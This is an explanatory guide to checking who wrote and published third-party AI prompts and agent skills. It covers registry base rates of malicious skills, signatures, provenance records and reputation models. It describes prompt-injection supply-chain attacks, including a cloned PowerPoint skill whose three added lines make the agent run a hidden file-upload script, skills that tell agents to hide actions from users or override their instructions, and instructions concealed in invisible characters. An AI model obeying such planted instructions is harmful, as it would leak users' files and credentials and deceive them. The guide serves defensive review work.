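# Checking the source of third-party AI prompts: author reputation, community review and publication age

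## What third-party prompts are and what checking the source can show

A third-party prompt is a set of instructions for an AI model that an organisation uses but somebody outside it wrote, together with any files or settings supplied with it. Organisations adopt these prompts because good instructions take time to write and somebody has usually published a version already. A model acts on the text it receives, so an outside author has some influence over what the model does. With newer kinds of prompt, that can include reading files and running programs. A source check means examining who made and who distributed a prompt, and whether they deserve trust. A content check means reading the prompt or testing what it does.

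The simplest third-party prompt is text that someone copies from a web page into a chat window. It usually applies to one conversation, and a person sees the answer before acting on it. Software can fetch a template from a prompt library by name and send it to a model with nobody looking. Rules files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are stored in a project folder or user profile. A coding assistant loads them when it starts, so their instructions continue to apply from one session to the next.

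Among third-party prompts, agent skills give a stranger the most freedom over what to include. A skill is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md, which holds instructions in ordinary language, and the author may add scripts and reference files. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).

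### From the author to a running agent

Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of what can go wrong between creation and execution. Somebody copied a legitimate 484-line skill for handling PowerPoint files and published it with three extra lines. Those lines instructed the agent to run a "backup" script on the user's file, and the script silently uploaded the file to an outside server.

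The copy appeared on skillsmp.com, a registry, or public catalogue, of skills. The registry finds its entries by crawling public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and does not vet the entries. According to Li and colleagues, no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. Recognising the original author's work would have given a user good reason to trust 484 of the copy's lines, but no reason to trust the other three.

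Installing a skill takes one approval. From then on, the agent loads the skill's name and description whenever it starts. When a request seems to match the description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md and follows it. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and sees the output but not the code. The script's access depends on the product. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Someone who installed the altered PowerPoint skill would get the presentation change they asked for and have little reason to suspect an upload.

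The user's approval also remains in force after the text changes. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in which the user agrees to a description, but the agent gains standing permission to do whatever it is able to do, even if the publisher later rewrites the instructions. Attackers have exploited this gap. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered research by the security firm Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned skills and later added credential-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

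### When a prompt carries settings

A prompt can do harm even if none of its text is hostile. LangSmith, a platform from the company LangChain for building and testing applications that use language models, has a public hub where users share prompts and ready-made agents. An agent on the hub could include a setting specifying the server that would relay its traffic to the model. Researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could set this to their own server and then share the agent.

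The Hacker News (2025), quoting Noma's report, said that anyone who found the agent and pressed "Try It" sent their prompts, uploaded files and OpenAI API key (the credential that gives access to a paid account) through the attacker's server. Cloning the agent into a company's own workspace also copied the setting, so the leak could continue indefinitely with no visible sign. Noma disclosed the flaw on 29 October 2024, and on 6 November LangChain deployed a fix that also warns users who clone an agent with a custom proxy. The Hacker News described what the flaw made possible and named no victims.

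The underlying problem remained after that fix. In July 2026 a vulnerability notice, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), covered the code library that developers use to pull prompts from the same hub into their applications. The library rebuilt any software objects a prompt described, which could include a connection to a model at an address the publisher chose. The notice advises developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration". Newer versions of the library block developers from pulling another party's public prompt unless they set a flag whose name begins with "dangerously". OSV recommends setting it only after reviewing the contents, "not merely the publishing account".

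This is the most relevant case so far for anyone who adopts plain prompts, because a library template looks like text and many people will review it as text. A reviewer needs to see the whole package, including the model address, the request headers and any reference to stored secrets.

### What each kind of check misses

Content checks fail when the harmful part of a skill is invisible, absent or inactive at the time of the check. Some authors deliberately hide instructions from reviewers, a practice described in VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), an analysis of 35,878 skills. Liu and colleagues found instructions in comments and in invisible Unicode characters. Other skills fetch the harmful part from a remote address when they run, so whoever controls that address can change the skill's behaviour after any review. In *Technical Report*,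 a study by the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found downloads of this general kind in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, the registry for the personal AI agent OpenClaw, and in 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

Information about the source can help here. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines ClawHub's own automated verdicts on 67,453 skills. The registry judged 206 of them malicious, including 50 that none of its three scanners had flagged. The verdicts on those 50 came from provenance, metadata and moderation context. This is some evidence that facts from outside the files can help identify malicious skills that scanners miss, but it is weaker than it may seem because no human confirmed the verdicts in the released data, and some reflect policy more than deceit. For example, one skill labelled malicious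 openly advertised ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which a reader could have learned from the text.

Source checks can also miss problems, because a well-known author can publish something careless. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a Roku television device, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The registry rated it suspicious because it included poorly disclosed ways to issue commands remotely. The skill was genuine and the author meant no harm, but a user who checked only the author's name would have installed these features too.

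A thief can also take over a good account. OSV describes this risk for prompts from a company's own workspace, where an attacker with a leaked key can replace a prompt and applications will pull the replacement without a warning. A source check also reveals almost nothing about a newcomer with no history, honest or not. It cannot clear a prompt on its own, but it can change how suspicious a reviewer should be before opening the file. Sometimes it can end the review early, for instance when the publisher turns out to be impersonating someone.

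### How Liu and colleagues counted malicious skills

How suspicious to be of third-party prompts depends partly on how common malicious ones are. In one of the most careful attempts to find out, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 (25,187 from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com). They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that gathers passwords, and used a language model to look for manipulative wording that a text search would miss. This left 4,287 possibly malicious skills.

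Suspicious code is often innocent, so the researchers ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and watched it for up to 60 seconds. In 762 cases they saw behaviour that warranted a closer look, such as a connection to an undocumented address. Two researchers independently reviewed each case and called a skill malicious only if it showed a harmful behaviour, the evidence suggested intent rather than a bug, and both rated it at least "probable". That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection, all of which the registries later removed. Most of the 605 rejected cases were benign tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers.

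Those 157 skills contained 632 vulnerabilities, the researchers' term for individual harmful elements. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in the natural-language file SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code. This matters for plain prompts, which are also text, but much of that harmful text told the agent to download and run a program, which does nothing in a chat window without tools. About a third of the vulnerabilities (209 of 632) attacked the model through wording alone, such as by overriding the user's instructions or telling the agent to keep quiet about an action, and these carry over most directly to rules files and copied text. One publisher, working from a template, produced 85 of the 157 skills and 58.5% of the vulnerabilities, so the 84.2% partly reflects a single attacker's habits.

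The researchers regard 157 as a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, the full set would contain roughly 80 more malicious skills, raising the overall rate to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that never fired during the 60-second test. Counting all of those as malicious would raise the rate above 4%. That figure is not a sound estimate, because a dormant trigger doesn't prove intent, but it shows how much the rate depends on what a study counts as malicious.

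### Why published base rates disagree

The base rate is the share of items in a collection that are malicious. Published base rates for agent skills differ by a factor of more than 70. The highest full count comes from the security company Koi, which audited every skill on ClawHub in early February 2026 and reported that 341 were malicious.

| Count by | Collection | What counted as malicious | Result | Base rate |
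|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a test run, plus agreement of two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi | All of ClawHub, early February 2026 | Findings of an audit, each validated by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Historical copy of ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | Scanner flag, then manual confirmation | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
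| Koc and colleagues | Latest versions on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | The registry's automated verdict | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% |

Most of the difference between the top two rows comes from one attacker. Of the 341 skills that Koi found, 335 belonged to one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without it, 6 skills remain out of 2,522, or 0.24%. The figure from Liu and colleagues likewise drops to 0.07% without its largest publisher. A base rate for skills is therefore a poor guide to steady background risk, because it mostly reflects whether a mass publisher was active in that registry at the time.

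The date of each estimate also matters, because the registry grew quickly. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender analysed from the first few weeks carried malicious payloads. By 16 February, Koi had raised its own count of malicious skills to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8%. The catalogue that Koc and colleagues sampled in May was more than six times that size.

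The rate a study reports also depends on whether it counts everything ever listed or only what a user can still install. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked from a historical copy, and only 8 of their 76 malicious skills were still available when they published. The rate of known malicious skills on ClawHub that day was therefore much lower than 1.9%, though the number of undiscovered ones was unknown.

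Koi reported 341 malicious skills and Snyk reported 76, although they studied the same registry in nearly the same week. Snyk's count is probably lower because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their scanners had flagged, so 76 is a minimum. Different treatment of copies does not explain the gap, because Snyk counted a malicious skill again whenever it reappeared under a new name or author. Snyk's scanners found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's share, although the two sets need not overlap. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit of ClawHub that used a different method, lists 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as "likely malicious".

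Figures that count every flagged skill as malicious can mislead. In *SkillsMetric* (2026), an automated tool flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills, but manual inspection showed that the highest scorers were mostly legitimate security tools. ClawHub's review in May rated 37.8% of skills suspicious, which Koc and colleagues describe as a call for review, not an accusation. They also say their data should not be used to estimate how common malicious skills are. The proportions in test collections can also mislead. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 7,505 malicious skills with a main set of 2,235 benign ones, a mix that is suitable for testing detectors but unlike any real registry.

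All of these counts concern skills. The closest evidence for plain prompts is an earlier survey by Shen and colleagues of custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users configure mainly with written instructions. According to Liu and colleagues, the survey found policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 custom GPTs (0.27%). A policy violation may not harm anyone who uses the prompt, so this figure doesn't measure how many prompts are harmful to their users.

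It seems reasonable to start by assuming that a few in a thousand skills on an open registry are malicious in a quiet period, and about one in ten during a known attack campaign.

### Using a base rate with a likelihood ratio

A base rate describes a collection. To say something about one prompt, a reviewer needs signs, and needs to know how much each sign is worth. The measure for this is the likelihood ratio:

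likelihood ratio = share of malicious prompts that show the sign ÷ share of harmless prompts that show it

Multiplying the odds of malice by this ratio gives the new odds. A worked example can use the data from Koc and colleagues, with a VirusTotal flag as the sign. VirusTotal is a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. The example counts every skill without a malicious verdict as harmless.

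- The flag appears on 150 of the 206 malicious skills, or 72.8%.
- It appears on 5,075 of the other 67,247, or 7.55%.
- The likelihood ratio is 72.8 ÷ 7.55, or about 9.6.
- Before the flag, the odds of malice are 206 to 67,247, or about 1 to 326.
- After the flag, they are 9.6 to 326, or about 1 to 34.

A flagged skill thus has roughly a 3% chance of being malicious. That is nearly ten times the starting figure, but still far too low to show that the skill is malicious. The true ratio may be lower, because the registry considered VirusTotal's result in its own review.

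The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends on how common malicious skills are in the collection. If the ratio had held on ClawHub in early February, when Koi estimated that 11.9% of skills were malicious, a flagged skill would have had about a 57% chance of being malicious.

A scanner's false alarm rate matters at least as much as its detection rate. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a test in which Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills but also 33 of 60 benign ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so a flag only slightly raises the odds that a skill is malicious. The detector in *SkillGate* (2026) caught a smaller share of malicious files, 76.9%, but flagged only 1.13% of benign ones, for a ratio of about 68. The two tests used different files, so these figures do not show which tool is better.

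Reassuring signs work by the same arithmetic, with ratios below 1. The absence of a VirusTotal flag has a ratio of about 0.3 in the May data and lowers the chance of malice from 0.31% to 0.09%. Much of what a source check finds, such as a long record or a verified name, is reassuring, but it helps only to the extent that attackers have trouble producing it. A reviewer can multiply the ratios of two signs only if the signs are independent. If one purchase of fake accounts produces both the stars and the friendly comments, they count as a single sign.

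Finally, a ratio measured on one attacker's output may be a poor guide to the next attacker's. Among the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 83 of the 85 from the largest publisher combined credential harvesting with remote script execution, compared with only 5 of the 72 from other publishers.

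## Finding out who published a prompt

The author of a prompt is whoever wrote it, and the publisher is the account that uploaded a particular copy. Often they are the same person. When they are not, a reviewer who trusts the author's name is extending that trust to a stranger. Four steps keep the two apart:

1. Find the original, in a place that the claimed author controls.
2. Compare the copy on offer with the original, line by line and file by file.
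3. Confirm that the publishing account belongs to the claimed author, through a channel the author controls, such as an official website or a known repository.
4. Record the exact version, so that later checks refer to the same text.

An organisation that finds the original prompt can often install it and ignore the copy. Comparing the two is useful when the copy offers something the original lacks, or when somebody in the organisation already uses the copy.

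### Finding the original

A listing usually names its own source, but that information still needs checking. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the manual for the agent's skill commands, describes a "verify" command that links to the exact source version only if ClawHub itself worked out where the files came from. If the publisher merely declared an address, the command leaves it in the raw output and does not present it as verified.

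GitHub's installer for skills, released in April 2026, records where a skill came from. According to GitHub (2026), the "gh skill" command writes the source repository, the version reference and a hash of the source folder into SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file when people copy it. Reviewers can use this record to decide where to look first, but anyone can edit it, and GitHub's *gh skill publish* documentation shows that the publishing command removes it.

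For a plain prompt with no such note, the practical method is to search for a distinctive sentence from it in quotation marks. The search may find several copies, since people copy prompts and skills freely. The earliest date is a poor way to choose among them because whoever makes a commit on GitHub can set its date. A copy linked from the author's own website or documentation is a much better candidate.

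### Comparing the copy: three lines in 487

The altered PowerPoint skill that Liu and colleagues found shows why the comparison has to cover every line and every file. The copy was 98.3% identical to the original by their measure of text similarity, and only three of its 487 lines were new. One was an instruction to run the backup script, another gave the command, and the third repeated the instruction with "IMPORTANT" in front.

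None of the three lines mentions a network or an upload. The upload code was in a separate file, file_backup.py, which the attacker had added to the folder. A reviewer who compared only the two SKILL.md files would have found the new lines and might have taken them for a sensible precaution. A reviewer who also compared the lists of files would have found the extra script and could have discovered the upload by reading it.

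A high similarity score doesn't show that a copy is safe. A rule that accepted anything above 95% would have passed this one, so the reviewer needs an explanation for each difference, however small. The reviewer should compare the raw text, because comments and invisible characters don't show on a formatted page. The copy should also be compared with the same version of the original, so that ordinary updates don't appear as differences. Lines added by GitHub's installer are an expected, harmless difference.

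Comparing hashes can be quicker when the local copy should be identical to the published one. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation describes a service that takes the hash of a local skill folder and returns the matching ClawHub version. A match shows that the folder is what the registry published under that name, but not that the registry's copy matches the author's. A mismatch can be harmless, because ClawHub sometimes adds a generated description file that changes the hash.

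Plain prompts are easier to compare than skills because each is usually a single text. The more common problem is that nobody can tell which version is the original.

### Confirming the account behind the name

Names mislead even where the registry has a rule against it. Many package registries use scopes, which are prefixes such as @openclaw/ that indicate who published an item. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, only authorised members of an organisation can publish under its scope. ClawHub had the same rule on paper. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reported what the security company Manifold Security found when it checked in June 2026. Of the 1,508 plugins in ClawHub's catalogue, 557 carried a scope, and 23 of those used the @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ prefix although unrelated accounts owned them. (Plugins are a separate kind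 of listing from skills, and all 23 could execute code.)

*23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*, HEAL Security's repost of a Cyber Security News report, describes plugins with names such as @openclaw/security-gate and @openclaw/fiat-wallet, which anyone might take for official tools. Fifteen accounts owned the 23 plugins, and two of those accounts held five each. ClawHub's own scanner had rated 17 of the plugins clean, including security-gate. Those ratings were not necessarily errors, because the scanner checked content and the problem was who owned the plugins. Manifold reviewed all 23 by hand and found no malicious code.

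Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all of them and added a procedure for disputing names. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that the gap arose because ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for their owners for every package already published. A reviewer should check when a registry began to enforce its naming rule and whether it checked older listings against it.

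Some of the 23 publishers may have meant only "made for OpenClaw". The largest publisher in the data from Liu and colleagues clearly meant to deceive. It impersonated 85 brands in 15 industries, tailoring the visible parts of each skill to the brand and reusing 26 identical lines throughout. In those lines, it assured users that their credentials were "never transmitted", while the skill downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server. Liu and colleagues selected these skills because they were malicious, so their data can't be used to estimate how often a false name conceals an attack, and Manifold's sample of 23 is small. An organisation rarely needs to know whether a publisher meant to deceive, because it loses little by rejecting a prompt whose name makes a false claim, and an honest publisher can rename it.

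The evidence that an account is genuine has to come from the author's side. Any publisher can put a company's web address on a profile page, but only the company can put the publisher's account name on its website. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, which sets out ClawHub's dispute procedure, lists the kinds of proof that help its staff decide who owns a name. Most of them are public, so a reviewer can look for the same things:

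- the history of the GitHub organisation, repository, releases or maintainers
- official project documentation that names the account
- proof that the claimant controls the project's website or email domain
- control of the matching name on an established package registry such as npm or PyPI

One good link from this list is usually enough. If there is none, it may help to write to the address on the project's official site and ask whether the account belongs to the project. None of these checks helps if a thief has taken over the real account.

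### Recording the exact version

Finally, the reviewer should write down what they checked. For a skill, that means the source address, the publishing account, the commit or hash, and the date. The record should include the account as well as the skill's name because ClawHub lets owners rename a skill or transfer it to another user, and after a rename the old name redirects to the new one.

On GitHub, a repository's owner can normally move a version label, or tag, such as "v1.2.0" to different content. But if the publisher has made a release immutable, even the repository's administrators cannot alter it afterwards. A commit hash is computed from the content and cannot be reused for anything else, and GitHub recommends pinning to a commit for maximum reproducibility.

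A prompt copied from a web page has no commit to identify its version, so the organisation can save the full text with its address and date, compute a hash of the saved file, and treat that file as the approved version.

### What signatures, provenance records and badges bind together

Several technical marks are meant to automate part of the work of identifying a prompt's publisher. The simplest is a checksum, a hash that the publisher posts beside a file so that users can check that their download matches. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a checksum verifies the file's content but not its origin. Someone who can replace the file on a website can often replace the checksum too.

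A digital signature can help identify who published a prompt. The author computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, and users check the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of that private key signed exactly these files. Somebody must still establish whose key it is, usually by issuing a certificate or by publishing the public key on a site the author controls. Skills leave registries and pass through mirrors, company caches or re-hosted copies. Kalu and Davis argue that signatures have an advantage over a registry's own controls because users can still check them after a file leaves the registry.

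The chip company NVIDIA signs the skills in its catalogue, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes the procedure. NVIDIA scans and reviews a skill, completes a "skill card" describing it, and then signs the whole folder, including scripts and reference files. The signature is a separate file named skill.oms.sig. To check it, a user runs a verification tool with that file, the skill folder and NVIDIA's root certificate. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed file or, in strict mode, added a file.

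If the PowerPoint skill's author had signed it this way, the altered copy would not have matched the original signature. But the attacker could have left the signature out or signed the copy with a different key, so a signature protects only users who know to expect one and know whose it should be.

The example commands in NVIDIA's announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files, so an added script would pass verification as long as the signed files were intact. The documentation recommends strict verification for production use. It also directs users to download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills, so an intruder who controlled the repository could replace both. Keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier, trusted download reduces that risk.

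A provenance record links a file to the automated process that built it. On npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, this often involves "keyless" signing, in which the build process receives a short-lived certificate, so the author doesn't have to guard a long-lived key. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that the certificate names the repository, the branch or tag, and the workflow file that ran the build, so a user can trace the package back to them. GitHub's installer writes similar facts into SKILL.md but doesn't sign them.

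Verified badges vary most because each company defines its own. On ClawHub, administrators decide which publishers count as trusted, and only those may publish plugins in the official channel. OpenClaw runs a trust check before it downloads a community skill but skips it for skills from official publishers, so if administrators grant that status by mistake, users can download the publisher's skills without that check. NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" when it has catalogued, scanned, signed and documented it. These skills come from NVIDIA's own product teams, so the company is checking its own work.

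| Mark | What it connects | Who vouches for the connection | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | A file and a published hash | Whoever posted the hash | The poster may be an impostor |
| Digital signature | A set of files and a key | Whoever certifies or publishes the key | The signer may be hostile or careless |
| Provenance record | A file and the process that built it | The build service and the certificate issuer | The repository may contain harmful material |
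| Verified badge | An account or listing and a company's approval | The company that grants the badge | The company may have checked very little |

None of these marks shows whether a publisher means harm. An attacker can sign a malicious skill with their own key and build it through a public workflow, and every check will correctly succeed. As NVIDIA says, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." A signature can, however, make it harder to impersonate a publisher with a good reputation.

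### How release evidence performed on npm

The best data on how such evidence works in practice comes from ordinary software packages. In November 2025 pnpm, a tool that installs packages from npm, introduced an optional policy that refuses any version of a package with weaker evidence than an earlier version. The reason is that if earlier releases came with provenance and a new one does not, somebody may have stolen a maintainer's password and uploaded the new release by hand.

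Santos-Grueiro tested how often the policy causes problems and how often it would help. In September 2026, he measured the problems by trying to resolve the latest versions of 1,000 of the most downloaded npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The policy blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others. Most blocks came from backports, which are fixes that maintainers make to an older line of a package and often publish by hand. One legitimate security fix, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

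To measure the benefit, he reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The policy flagged 17 of those releases, but the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 past it by using the access they already had to add the missing evidence. He also examined npm malware advisories since April 2023 and found that only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence for the policy to compare. Two campaigns accounted for about half of those packages.

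He also tested a stricter approach that raises an alert whenever the signer's identity changes. When it compared the full identity in the certificate, it raised an alert on 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, mainly because the certificate names the branch or tag, which often changes with each release. Comparing only the repository's name should avoid many of these alerts, but it would miss a change within the repository. No version of the pnpm policy that he tested could distinguish a recent backport from an attack.

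The study covers software packages and attacks with stolen credentials, so its percentages do not apply to prompts. Its main difficulty is probably worse for prompts, because a new release can only be compared with earlier ones that carry evidence. In the study's samples, which favour packages with frequent releases, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had a keyless signature on at least one release. Most skills are young and have nothing comparable. A reviewer can still make the comparison by hand. If an author who normally signs releases publishes one without a signature, the reviewer has good reason to ask why before installing it. The presence of a signature deserves less weight, because many of the flagged attackers could have produced the evidence.

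### Which skill registries offer signing

ClawHub did not offer signing in the period the available evidence covers. Koc and colleagues, two of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, describe it as "proposed, not yet implemented" in their account of the registry as of 31 May 2026. In July, OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation still described a missing signature as informational, meaning it did not make verification fail. The October version of the manual describes the verification command without mentioning signatures.

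The sites skills.rest and skillsmp.com only index GitHub repositories, so a signature on one of their listings would have to come from the repository's author. GitHub's installer offers pinning, hashes and immutable releases, which show whether a skill has changed, but GitHub warns that skills are "not verified by GitHub". NVIDIA signs skills for its own catalogue and calls the effort an experiment.

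Most third-party skills and nearly all plain prompts have no signature to check, so a reviewer has to establish the publisher's identity by hand.

### When the author remains unknown

Sometimes the search turns up only an account name, with no information about who is behind it. The reviewer should then record the author as unknown and give the prompt no credit for its source, but should not treat it as hostile, since many harmless prompts circulate without a named author. The case for using the prompt then depends only on its content and on how little it could do if it turned out to be harmful.

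If the author of a plain-text prompt is unknown, the organisation can easily replace it. Someone can read the prompt, take the ideas that seem useful and write a new version, which leaves no outside wording for an attacker to have tampered with. The same approach works for the instructions in many skills, provided that the new version leaves out the original scripts, settings and remote addresses. If the scripts are what make the skill useful, or if it needs passwords or access to private files, an unknown author is a good reason to look for an alternative from a publisher the organisation can identify.

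Unlike an unknown author, someone who has published under one pseudonym from one repository for years has an identity that a reviewer can check, even if nobody knows their legal name. Santos-Grueiro tested identity checks that work on this principle. They compare the signer, key or publishing account with earlier ones, without identifying the person. In disputes, ClawHub similarly asks for evidence that the claimant controls a repository, domain or package name, and tells people not to post personal identity documents.

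There is a good case for accepting authors who use a stable pseudonym, because it lets a reader connect today's prompt with the author's earlier work. Some people also have sound reasons to keep their legal names off the internet. Requiring verified legal names would exclude most of what the registries carry, since none of the skill marketplaces Li and colleagues examined tied publication to a verified identity at the time. It would also not protect against stolen accounts.

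An attacker whose pseudonymous account loses its reputation can open another the same day, whereas a company with a registered name has customers and a legal address. This is a strong reason to distrust a new pseudonym but a much weaker one to distrust an old pseudonym, whose owner would lose years of accumulated trust. Even an old pseudonym is not enough when an organisation needs to hold the publisher to a contract, for instance because a failure would harm its own customers. The organisation then needs a supplier with a legal name, and a signature from an anonymous key does not meet that need.

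## Judging an author's track record

A reviewer who knows which account published a prompt can look at the account owner's earlier work. Agent skills have existed only since October 2025, so nobody has a long record of writing them. The useful evidence usually comes from an author's other work under the same name, such as software or technical documentation. People who write plain prompts are harder to judge, because few keep a public history of their prompts.

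### What counts as a record

The table lists five parts of an author's track record, from hardest to easiest for an attacker to fake. This order is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Part of the record | What to look for | How an attacker could fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to lose | A business, job or project that public misconduct would damage | Build something of real value first | Very high |
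| Projects others depend on | Established projects, run by other people, that use the author's work | Do useful work for years | High |
| Security reports handled well | Dated reports from identifiable outsiders, followed by fixes and public notices | Stage reports and fixes with second accounts | Moderate |
| A reachable legal person | A registered company or named person who answers at an address found independently | Register a shell company or impersonate a real one | Low to moderate |
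| Years under one identity | Regular activity that other people responded to at the time | Open accounts early and backdate the work | Low |

An attacker who steals an established account gets most of this without paying for it.

Past security problems can count in an author's favour if the author fixed them quickly and told users, because they show a reviewer how the author handles flaws. LangChain, for example, took eight days to fix the flaw that Noma Security reported in its prompt hub. A project with no reported vulnerabilities may be sound, or nobody may have looked for any.

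GitHub verifies publishers of Marketplace apps by checking that it can contact them, that their organisation uses two-factor login and that it controls its web domain, according to *Applying for publisher verification for your organization*. The process doesn't cover skills, and a dishonest company could pass all three checks.

In markets where AI agents buy services, the cost of faking a reputation varies with how the reputation is calculated. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies 66 million small payments that agents made over 157 days. It cites an estimate that attackers can manipulate a provider's median reputation for about a quarter of a cent by paying themselves from accounts they control. The paper's own ratings start from the providers a buyer already pays and follow the payments of those providers' other customers. To enter that network, an attacker has to spend real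 money with a business the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the strongest version of these ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts shared customers.

Most prompts are free, so a reviewer can't follow payments, but can apply the same idea by starting from projects the organisation already trusts. If one of them depends on the author's software or links to the author's work, that deserves more weight than any number of endorsements from strangers. An attacker can create a hundred accounts that praise one another, but to get the same recognition from an established project, they would have to persuade its maintainers to use or link to their work.

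### Why newcomers have to earn trust

Trusting every new author until they do something wrong fails when a new name is free, even though it would be fairer. Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that someone who misbehaves can drop the spoiled name and return as a newcomer, so trusting every newcomer means also trusting people who have just been caught.

Their argument uses a repeated game. In each round, the system pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Players can see what each name has done in earlier rounds. After every round, a fixed share of the players leave and new ones replace them.

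When players cannot change names, a simple rule sustains cooperation: each player cooperates with anyone who did not break the rule in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, take the payoff of 2, and change names to avoid punishment. Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to cheat the newcomer some of the time. This happens just often enough that nobody gains by abandoning a good name and starting again.

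The price falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is about

1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Over a whole lifetime in the game, each player loses roughly half a unit.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can lose much less than 5%. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated helps little in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble in nearly every round, so newcomers are still punished almost all the time.

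Charging for new names helps, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will keep out poor but honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one pseudonym per community. A trusted intermediary would check that nobody received a second one, and cryptography would prevent the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. That would preserve privacy and remove the reason to distrust newcomers. On today's skill registries, anyone who can open another GitHub account can usually get another name.

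For prompts, a newcomer's dues are closer reading, tighter limits on access and a slower decision. These measures need to be strong enough to prevent harm, not just discourage it, because a cheat in the game gains only one extra unit, while someone who publishes a skill that steals the password to a company's cloud account could earn far more than they would lose from any delay.

### When a good reputation becomes worth spending

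Reputation restrains an author only if keeping it is worth more than misusing it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for AI agents that sell services under names they can abandon. An agent's reputation consists of its average score and the amount of evidence behind that score. As both improve, customers entrust the agent with more business. In each period the agent can work honestly and collect a fee, or take part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation.

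A better reputation therefore has two opposite effects: the agent has more future income to lose, and also more to steal. When reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ > f ÷ (1 − β)

where θ is the share of entrusted value that a cheat can take, f is the fee for honest work as a share of the same value, and β is the weight the agent gives to next period's income compared with this period's. The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee indefinitely.

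In most of their simulations, Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06. With these settings, an agent with a β of 0.9 values the future fees at 0.6 and becomes more tempted to cheat as its reputation grows. A more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, values them at 1.2 and becomes less tempted. Greater temptation doesn't necessarily mean that cheating is profitable. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real market.

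They also find that cheating usually benefits an agent in fewer situations when the punishment is losing its name and whole record than when it keeps the name with a lower score. A reviewer can apply the same principle by disregarding ten good years if an author was caught stealing data in the eleventh. Requiring a deposit that a cheat would forfeit also generally makes cheating less attractive, but it raises the cost of honest work and can lower its quality.

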